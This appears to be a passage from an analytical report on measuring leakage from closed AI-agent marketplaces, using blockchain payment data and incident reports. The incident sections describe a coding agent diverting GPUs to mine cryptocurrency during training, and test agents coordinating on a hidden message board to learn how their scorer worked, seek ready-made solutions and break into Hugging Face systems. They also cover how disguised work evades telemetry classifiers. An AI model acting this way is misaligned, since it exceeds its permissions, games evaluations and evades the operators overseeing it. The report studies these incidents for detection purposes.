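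Bitquery found 9.7 million payments worth $35.9 million on Base alone in August. *The Web4 Agent Economy*, which counted only payments relayed by known facilitators, found 11.6 million worth $639,049 on Base in the 30 days to early August. The numbers of payments are similar, but Bitquery's total value is 56 times as large because a small number of large payments account for most of the money. About $7 million of Bitquery's total went through the merchant checkout, which a count based on facilitators would probably leave out.

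Even the remaining payments are concentrated. Bitquery treated very small payments as the sign of an agent, and two sets of repeated payments made up 83% of them. On Base, one wallet sent 13.2 million payments to one address in 52 days. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses cycled 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent among a few dozen recipients, totaling about $57,000. Excluding both sets leaves about 2.2 million payments a month.

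Hodge began with $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions that known facilitators had settled on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. That left $25.6 million. He then applied two tests for whether an agent had made the payments:

- **The permissive test** counts any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in price.
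- **The strict test** also requires the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in a public agent registry or to have paid more than one seller.

Agents account for 7.5% of the screened value (about $1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6% (about $154,000) under the strict test. These estimates depend heavily on the requirement that prices vary. Hodge assumes that an agent shops around while a simple script repeats one purchase, and he acknowledges that an agent built to buy one thing would count as a script.

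In October 2026 the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis published a more optimistic account, in a report that BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* identifies as the *Geography of Crypto Report 2026*. Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026) reports that the firm counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, and that 87% were for less than 10 cents. Chainalysis must have used a narrower counting rule than Ling and colleagues. Their 136.7 million by 23 June, plus the 11.6 million in *The Web4 Agent Economy*'s July window, already exceeds 148 million.

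Chainalysis also reports that about 90% of wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71% a year earlier, and interprets this as a sign of lasting use. The Turkish report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* explains that the rate covers only wallets that paid on at least two separate days. Ling and colleagues found that 73% of payers on Base were active on a single day. If that share still holds, the rate describes only about a quarter of wallets, all of which had already returned to pay on a second day.

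Other totals differ for similar reasons. Visa gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million for 109.6 million x402 transactions since May 2025. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports about 75 million payments worth $24 million in July 2026 alone, which exceeds Visa's adjusted dollar total for the protocol's whole history.

Sources also disagree about whether any blockchain has a real market of agents. Bitquery thinks Solana comes closest, because no seller there took more than 5.4% of very small payments on the day it sampled. Ling and colleagues found that one recipient on Solana took 64.5% of payments over the 280 days they studied. Bitquery counted every very small transfer whose network fee someone else had paid, and it admits that these may include spam. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers through known facilitators.

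Most of these sources have a commercial interest in agent payments. TRM Labs sells blockchain monitoring, and Hodge ends by saying that agent commerce will need "agentic compliance". Bitquery ends its article by inviting readers to use its data service. Chainalysis sells blockchain analysis, and Visa contributed to the Machine Payments Protocol, a rival to x402. But TRM and Bitquery both concluded that agents move very little money, which a promoter of agent payments would be unlikely to publish. Ling and colleagues, who work at universities, reached a similar conclusion by tracing the money, so the broad finding doesn't depend on either firm.

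### Registered agents and active ones

To compute a migration rate, an operator needs to recognise its agents when they turn up elsewhere. The most developed public directory is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain. Registration gives an agent an identifier to which other parties can attach feedback.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* collected both kinds of record from every blockchain with registered agents, and they point to different places:

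| Blockchain | Registered identities | Feedback records | Records per identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain | 238,206 | 11,705 | 0.05 |
| Base | 40,591 | 418,959 | 10.3 |
| Ethereum | 29,172 | 3,209 | 0.11 |
| Celo | 9,701 | 27,091 | 2.8 |
| 22 others | 68,995 | 66,306 | 0.96 |

An operator tracking registrations would conclude that agents were gathering on BNB Smart Chain, while feedback would point to Base. Feedback is the better guide because it implies that somebody used the agent, but it may be as easy to fake as payments.

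To check whether registered agents were active, the same study sampled 746 identities on three blockchains and found the wallets linked to them. Of the 605 distinct wallets, 445 (74%) had sent at least one transaction in the first seven months of 2026.

That share is probably well above the share for the whole registry. The sample included only identities that publish a tool for other agents to use, about 5% of all registrations, and their owners had already made some effort. An identity counted as active if its wallet had at least one transaction of any kind in seven months, including a token swap. When an identity had no wallet of its own, the researchers used its owner's, so some of the activity may have been a person's. On BNB Smart Chain, 91% of sampled wallets were active, but identities of the sampled kind made up only 1.5% of registrations there. The sample therefore suggests that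 a little over 1% of that chain's identities were active, and it doesn't cover the rest.

The sample also had 23% more identities than wallets, because some wallets were linked to several identities. If an owner in the data market registered five identities for one agent, an operator matching by identifier could count that agent as five migrants.

Registries also omit active agents. In the 30 days that *The Web4 Agent Economy* measured, 84,314 addresses on Base received x402 payments, about twice the number of identities registered there. Unless many identities each used several addresses to collect payments, at least half of the sellers were not registered on Base. Hodge reports that declaring ownership of an agent's address is voluntary and that most participants don't do it.

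Catalogues of services give an even more inflated impression. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 advertised x402 services on Base that led to only 811 payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings. An operator worried by the length of a rival venue's catalogue could be looking mostly at the output of two automated listing schemes.

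### Seller turnover

Public ledgers also let researchers test how stable an outside population is, instead of assuming stability when they count migration. Bitquery compared the 80,642 addresses on Base that received a signed payment in July 2026 with those that received one in August. Fewer than 6% appeared in both months, and nine in ten of August's sellers were new. The median seller earned $2.50 in August.

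The average conceals a sharp divide by how busy the sellers were:

| Payments received in July | Sellers | Still receiving payments in August |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 79,301 | 4.6% |
| 10 to 99 | 985 | 71.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 261 | 91.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 95 | 96.8% |

So only about 1,300 sellers had a steady trade, and roughly three quarters of them stayed.

With this much turnover, false matches can greatly inflate a measured migration rate. In the data market's May figures, 60 agents stopped trading and 12 of them turned up outside. The operator can't identify them by registration, so suppose it compares descriptions, prices and working hours, and wrongly links two unrelated agents only once in 100,000 comparisons. Base had about 49,000 new sellers in August. Checking the 60 missing agents against all of them takes 2.94 million comparisons and produces about 29 false matches, more than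 twice the number of real migrants. The measured migration rate would be around 10% instead of 3%.

Limiting the comparison to sellers with at least ten payments would remove nearly all the false matches. Comparing sixty agents with about 1,300 sellers makes 78,000 comparisons, with less than one false match expected. But this minimum would also exclude some real migrants. An agent that sells eight forecasts a month outside the market at $48 each takes away $384 of business, yet would fall below the minimum. A minimum monthly income, such as $50, would keep that seller and exclude most of the casual ones.

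Some of the busy sellers are not genuine, either. Ling and colleagues found that payers in manufactured and internal clusters were the most persistent on the network. Only about 2% of them were active on only one day, compared with 73% of payers overall. The recipients at the centre of those clusters would rank near the top by activity, so some of the 96.8% retention among the busiest sellers may reflect scripts that are still running.

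The high turnover may also be partly an illusion, because Bitquery counts addresses and a seller can use a new address at any time. There could be fewer sellers, with less turnover, than the table suggests, but an operator would have no simple way to tell which of the 49,000 newcomers were old sellers using new addresses.

### The smallest leak the records could reveal

Hodge estimates that agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month on x402 in 2026. That matches his strict test, which gives about $9,600 a month ($154,000 over 16 months). The permissive test would give about $120,000 a month. If the data market began to leak $2,000 a month through x402, its operator might hope to see the total rise.

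Suppose that six ordinary months came to $5,000, $7,000, $11,000, $9,000, $6,000 and $10,000, which are invented figures within Hodge's range. The average is $8,000 and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread around the average, is about $2,400. A leak of $2,000 would raise an average month to $10,000, the same total as one of the months without a leak.

If monthly totals followed a bell curve, an alarm set at $12,800, two standard deviations above the average, would go off falsely in only about one quiet month in 44. But it would catch a month with the $2,000 leak only about one time in eight. The alarm would catch four leaking months in five only if the leak reached about $6,800, the detection floor for this series and threshold. That is more than agents spent on the network in an entire quiet month.

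The operator could detect smaller steady leaks by waiting, because averages over many months vary less than single months. To separate a $2,000 rise in the monthly figure from chance at two standard errors, the operator would need about a year of figures before the leak and a year after it began, by which time $24,000 would have left.

The calculation also assumes that the ordinary level stays constant for two years, which nothing about x402 suggests. BeInCrypto, citing the data firm Artemis, reports that daily transactions fell from about 731,000 in December 2025 to 57,000 in February 2026. Ling and colleagues traced most of the largest jumps in daily payments on Base to particular operators starting or stopping campaigns. In June 2026 a single payer and recipient added nearly 400,000 payments a day. The largest sustained fall began on 1 January, the day the biggest facilitator introduced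 a fee for each payment, but some of the campaigns also wound down that month and the two effects can't be separated. A data-market operator monitoring payment counts would have had alarms for both rises and falls that had nothing to do with its own agents.

Hodge's series might miss the leak entirely. At $48 each, $2,000 buys about 42 forecasts. Neither of his tests would class the buyers as agents, because their average payment is well over a dollar. The earlier screen would have removed a seller with fewer than ten private customers, and a leak in its first month could not have lasted long enough for the strict test. Screens designed to find typical agent payments therefore remove large private sales between a few regular partners, which under the economic models are the trades most likely to leave the closed economy.

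The $2,000 leak is too small to notice in broader totals. It is 0.3% of the money that *The Web4 Agent Economy* counted on Base in 30 days, and less than 0.01% of Bitquery's August figure for the same chain.

An operator is better off looking for particular payments than for a rise in the total. It may already know some owners' wallet addresses from messages that mentioned them or from redemptions it paid in stablecoins. It could then apply a digital version of the delivery study's GPS rule, looking for a payment between two owners soon after their agents dropped a deal. A single match would be strong evidence. Most x402 payments are for less than 10 cents, so a $48 payment between two members would be easy to spot.

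The method depends on how many agents' addresses the operator knows. Suppose it knows 100 of 400, and the 42 private sales a month are spread evenly across the agents. It would then know both the buyer's and the seller's address in one sale out of 16, or two to three a month. It would know at least one address in seven sales out of 16, or about 18 a month. A payment between a known member and a stranger is much weaker evidence, though, because members are free to trade with outsiders. If the operator knew half the addresses, it would see both sides of about ten sales a month.

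Owners can respond by creating a new wallet for private deals, but that wallet needs funding, and Ling and colleagues used shared sources of funds to connect wallets that looked unrelated. The same inference can produce false accusations, because companies that hold wallets for customers often fund all of them from one treasury. If 300 of the data market's agents used the same wallet company, a rule based on shared funding would treat them as having one owner. An operator would have to identify and exclude such companies, which would also hide any private deals among their customers.

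The blockchain records a payment within moments, so a matched payment is a coincident signal of leakage. The only earlier signal is the funding of a new wallet, which now gives almost no warning. In late 2025, according to Grigera Naón's account of the Chainalysis report, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, that gap had fallen to 18 minutes.

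## Reports of diverted compute and of agents gathering at outside venues

Computing power can leave a closed economy without any payment that a public ledger would record, and agents can meet outside one without trading. Most of the evidence on both comes from incident reports, in which an organisation describes what went wrong on its own machines. These reports can show that such events happen, and sometimes in what order, but not how often.

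### Unrequested mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the best-known case. The team was training a coding agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to its results on many tasks. During training, the agent used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, doing calculations that a currency's network rewards with coins. No prompt had asked for mining and no task required it.

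The problem first appeared in a security log early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the training servers, including traffic that resembled mining. The team suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the alert times with its logs of the agent's actions and found that the odd traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was running code.

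The team stresses that the warning did not come from its training curves, which track a model's progress. The team doesn't mention comparing metered computing use with expected use, so the case can't show whether unexplained compute would have revealed the mining sooner. The comparison would have been difficult because normal use swings widely, with many GPUs partly idle while a training run waits for a few slow tasks to finish. An agent that mined during those lulls would use more power without slowing the training much.

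The team gives no start date, duration or amount of computing power, so nobody outside it can calculate how long the mining went undetected. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the paper first appeared in December 2025 and the team revised it in January. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) was published on 7 March. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, also gives the March date, but the mining happened at least two months earlier.

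All these accounts rely on the team's own statements. The team says the agent diverted GPU capacity, while the two press reports describe an attempt to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody has published how much was earned or who would have received it. The case is good evidence that an agent can divert compute without being told to, but it doesn't show how much value leaked out.

People also divert compute this way. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports mining code in 43 hosted AI applications. Forty-two were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and applications, and one was on Replicate, a similar service. An operator that found mining on its machines would have to check whether an owner had set it up before blaming an agent.

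### Detecting unauthorised work from power and usage data

GPUs continuously report their power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. These readings differ between kinds of work, though they don't show the data a chip is processing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine such readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. They built a classifier to tell whether a chip was training an AI model or doing something else, such as running a finished model or mining cryptocurrency.

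The classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. That is a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.03, compared with 0.22 for the best of the currency-crisis indicators. But more than half of the runs in the data were training runs. If only 10 of 1,000 jobs on an operator's machines were unauthorised training, the same classifier would catch nearly all 10 and wrongly flag about 30 others, so only about one alarm in four would be correct.

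The classifier was also less accurate when someone was trying to hide the work. Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 kinds of disguise and tested the classifier on each one after training it on the rest. It was right 92.2% of the time on average, or 95.2% without the disguises designed to exploit weaknesses found in earlier versions. Its accuracy was below 90% on five of the 20, and between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. Unfamiliar hardware could also lower its accuracy. A classifier trained on one data-centre GPU stayed above 90% on other data-centre models, but one trained on a consumer GPU often fell below 50% on data-centre chips. An operator that rents identical machines for all its agents could therefore expect much better results than one whose agents run on their owners' machines.

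The more basic limit is that power readings identify the kind of work but not the customer. An owner who trained a model in the data market for an outside client would stand out. Running a model to write forecasts is normal there, so an owner who wrote forecasts for that client would produce the same readings as everyone else. To detect those forecasts, the operator has to compare the meter readings with the task log, as the formula for unexplained compute does.

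Two examples from *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), a monitoring system for large computer clusters, show the value of checking power use against the job log. In the first, its developers altered recorded data to add 130 watts for 240 minutes on a machine with no scheduled job, and the system raised an alert covering exactly that period. In the second, a scheduled job pushed another machine's power use from 690 watts to bursts near 915. One stage of the system flagged the rise, but later stages classified the workload as routine, and no alert reached the staff. The routine rise was the larger of the two, so an alert based only on the size of the rise would have flagged the wrong machine. The simulated fault also used only about half a kilowatt-hour, worth a few cents, which is too little to notice on a monthly electricity bill. These two examples were selected, so they don't establish the system's error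 rate.

An operator can also miss diverted compute if it meters only how busy its chips are. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), researchers recorded six kinds of activity on one GPU. During simulated cryptocurrency mining, the standard measure of how busy the chip was read zero, while its clock speeds stayed high. When the researchers copied data out instead, power fell below the idle level. A power meter would therefore show nothing unusual if an owner copied out shipping records that the rules require to stay inside, and only network records might reveal the copying.

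Network records also exposed ROME. *CryptoCatch* (2026) presents a method that first looks for traffic resembling mining, then contacts the suspected destination to check whether it is a mining pool, a service through which miners combine their work. The paper reports that the second step cut false positives from an industry average of around 30% to below 5%. Requiring two signals works well here because an innocent connection that looks like mining will seldom also lead to a mining pool. However, the method depends on miners having a recognisable destination, whereas a forecast for a private client leaves as an ordinary file sent to an ordinary address.

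### Model access resold below the list price

Computing power can also have both an official and an unofficial price. AI companies sell access to their models at published prices, and their terms forbid customers to resell it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that resell access anyway, usually for less than the official price and without the official regional restrictions. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The trade closely resembles owners selling credits to each other against an operator's rules, although an AI company is not a closed agent economy and the buyers here were people.

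A low price could have three explanations, each with a different meaning for leakage:

- **Stolen access.** The reseller uses someone else's account, so value has left without payment.
- **Bulk discounts.** The reseller buys cheaply in volume and passes on part of the saving. It has broken the resale terms, but the AI company has been paid.
- **A cheaper model.** The reseller supplies something other than what it advertises, and little or nothing has leaked from the company whose model it names.

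Zhang and colleagues have direct evidence only on model substitution. They tested 24 endpoints, each a particular model offered by one of three resellers. Eleven failed a test of whether their answers matched the advertised model's characteristic patterns, and three more differed substantially from the official version. One Google model scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The test gives probabilities, not proof. The three resellers were also popular ones, so the results may not apply to the other 14 resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not see where the resellers got their access, so they could not tell whether it was stolen or discounted.

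The risk of getting a fake model widens the price gap, as the risk of fraud does in private sales of credits. Suppose official access costs $10 for a given amount of text and a reseller charges $4, a gap of −60%. If a buyer has a 46% chance of getting a model worth only $2, the purchase is worth about $6.32 on average. The reseller's price is 37% below that value, so more than a third of the apparent discount reflects the risk of a fake.

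Regional limits push the resale price up. Many of the researchers using these services worked in places such as China, where some official services are unavailable. A buyer who can't get access at the official price might pay more. The resale price then combines a discount for risk with a premium for access, so it could be close to the official price even when a great deal of access is being resold.

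The study also doesn't track prices over time, so it can't show whether the gap widened before resale grew. It does show that outsiders noticed late. The first record was public code. Zhang and colleagues began with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that called language models, 21 of which used a reseller's address. They updated their counts in December 2025, more than a year after those conferences. Four of the 17 services have since closed, so anyone collecting regular price quotes from them would have lost almost a quarter of the sample.

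### The message board at OpenAI

In the most precisely dated case of agents gathering where they shouldn't, agents that OpenAI was training and testing in supposedly separate environments began leaving messages for one another on an internal service. The case involved no sale. OpenAI's incident report dates the first note to 12 May 2026, when an agent that could not reach a file it needed asked whether another agent had it. Other agents started finding such notes the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, agents using a later version of the message board broke into part of Hugging Face's systems.

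OpenAI had four chances to notice before it understood what was happening:

| Date | What showed the activity | Days after the first note | Timing relative to the intrusion | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board | 14 | 46 days before | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raised an alert | 46 | 14 days before | Staff traced it to the board and let the test continue |
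| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the overloaded service | 54 | 6 days before | OpenAI took the service offline, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security monitoring tool raised an alert | 68 | 8 days after it began | OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July |

Whether the June alert was a leading or lagging indicator depends on which event an operator wants to predict. It came more than six weeks after agents began gathering, but two weeks before they caused harm outside. For an operator mainly worried about value leaving, the gathering itself would be the warning.

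The delay came more from failing to interpret the data than from lacking it. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident leaders did not understand the significance of the messages in early July, and that in hindsight some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) repeats the June account from OpenAI's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

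Once agents found the July board, they joined it far faster than staff could react. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that within a few hours of the board's first message on 8 July, over 50 agents had joined and exchanged more than a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. A signal checked weekly would have shown the board's creation and the attack in the same reading.

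METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions. On either account, the agents wanted better scores and had nothing to sell. No internal credit existed, so conversion demand and the price gap could not have changed. The migration rate would also have stayed at zero, because the agents were still running inside their tests while they used the board.

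The earliest sign may have been that the agent that wrote the first note needed a file it had no permitted way to get. METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat in July were usually ones whose tasks were impossible by mistake. An operator could track the share of tasks that agents can't finish with the resources inside the market, much as it would track refused redemption requests. In the data market, if forecasts kept failing for lack of one type of shipping record, owners would have a reason to look for it elsewhere. But tasks fail for many innocent reasons, and neither report shows how many agents with impossible tasks simply gave up.

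Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, which operated the agents, did. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after they broke in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not name the source. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company detected the attack with software that searches security records for anomalies and uses a language model to sort them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but as a customer checking on its own data, and did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July. The operator of a closed marketplace might likewise first learn from another venue that its agents have left, so it would be worth agreeing in advance on how other venues can report them.

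METR's account covers mainly the week of 7 to 13 July and doesn't verify OpenAI's dates for May and June. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts. They describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions without saying so.

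### Moltbook and the difficulty of counting agents

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened for AI agents on 27 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and none had to break out of a restricted environment to join. It is therefore a better guide than the OpenAI board to what an operator would see if its agents began spending time at an open venue.

Moltbook's headline count of agents is of little use. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (February 2026) reproduces a home page claiming more than 2.8 million agents. For *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) collected posts and comments up to 29 March and found 175,036 distinct accounts, or about one for every 16 agents claimed. The collection includes about 79% of comments, so a complete one would probably narrow the gap, but missing comments are unlikely to account for most of it.

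The security firm Wiz, which studied an exposed Moltbook database in February 2026, reported about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Linking an account to a human operator is optional, so the database may not have recorded every owner. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop. Ayan is more cautious, which seems right because the site doesn't stop people from taking part or check whether an account acts on its own. On 9 February, 73,750 accounts posted for the first time, about 43% of all accounts that posted during the two months. A few people may have been running large batches of accounts, or many owners may have been responding to the same incentive.

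The incentive was probably cryptocurrency tokens. Ayan classed 1,378,864 of 2,194,643 posts, or 62.8%, as token operations, and the share reached 96% on 9 February. Most of these posts were short lines of code claiming units of a new token, which an outside program then credited to the account. The rest launched tokens or registered a wallet address. Another 86,164 posts discussed cryptocurrency and finance in ordinary language, but they didn't necessarily promote a token.

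Ayan doesn't count the wallet posts separately, so the share of posts containing a payment address is unknown. A filter for payment references would have flagged most of the site if it counted every mention of a token, and fewer posts if it counted only addresses. Neither version would have measured private trade, because claiming a free token isn't payment for work.

On Moltbook, 58% of the accounts that made both token posts and conversational posts made a token post first, whereas the economic models predict that agents in private deals talk before they pay. Ayan suggests that owners may have set their agents to claim tokens first and redirected them later, perhaps as the rewards shrank. This is only weak evidence against the models, since the token posts were public claims and not purchases.

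A site built for conversation can also give agents the means to trade. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks accounts on one such site by how often they connect others in its network. The top twelve include one that helps agents launch tokens and another that tips agents in a token. If members of a closed market were already chatting on such a site, they could start paying one another there without anyone new joining.

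The migration rate would miss this for as long as those agents kept trading inside the closed marketplace. They probably would, because agents on Moltbook typically post on the side while doing other work, such as coding or acting as personal assistants. Nobody can compute the rate yet, because no public data link Moltbook accounts to a closed marketplace.

Ayan's dataset is public and could support a more useful test. Researchers could extract the wallet addresses that accounts posted and look up when each address first received a payment on Base, which these wallets use. The time from the post to the first payment would be a first estimate of how long payment references precede payments among real agents. Researchers would have to exclude addresses already in use when posted, and separate payments for work from token rewards.

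### Lead time when the undetected cases are missing

The measurable delays are short. Hugging Face took about two days to detect the intrusion. Someone at OpenAI saw the first board after about 14 days, and the company shut down the July board after 12 days. But these figures include only activity that somebody found, so they tend to leave out the longest delays.

Suppose agents in ten markets begin diverting compute on the same day. Operators discover four of the cases, after one, two, four and eight weeks, and the other six are still unnoticed after 12 weeks. A researcher who averaged the delays in the published reports would get just under four weeks, but the median delay across all ten cases is more than 12 weeks. The published average would be even lower if the operators who were slowest to notice were also the least willing to publish.

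Disclosed cases are also unusually easy to notice. Mining produced traffic that a firewall recognised, and the OpenAI agents sent enough messages to crash a service. An owner who quietly diverted a twentieth of a market's computing power to an outside client would do neither. The May board might never have become public if the July attack had not led OpenAI to search its older records.

Investigators who know an incident occurred will look back for warnings, and in a large company they will usually find some. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the same tool raised similar alerts in weeks when nothing followed. Without that number, nobody can calculate a noise-to-signal ratio or judge whether the alert was a good enough reason to stop the test.

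Even if a signal came first in all three known incidents, that would be weak evidence that it is reliable. A signal with a true hit rate of only 37% would still come first in all three about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The three incidents are also not a fair test of the five signals. The organisations already had firewalls and security monitoring, so those raised the alarm. None of the organisations reports having tracked unexplained compute or anything like a migration rate, so neither signal could have come first.

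More cases exist than the public accounts describe. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such events systematically. Measuring lead time would require the logs to include alerts that staff dismissed and each incident's estimated start and discovery date.
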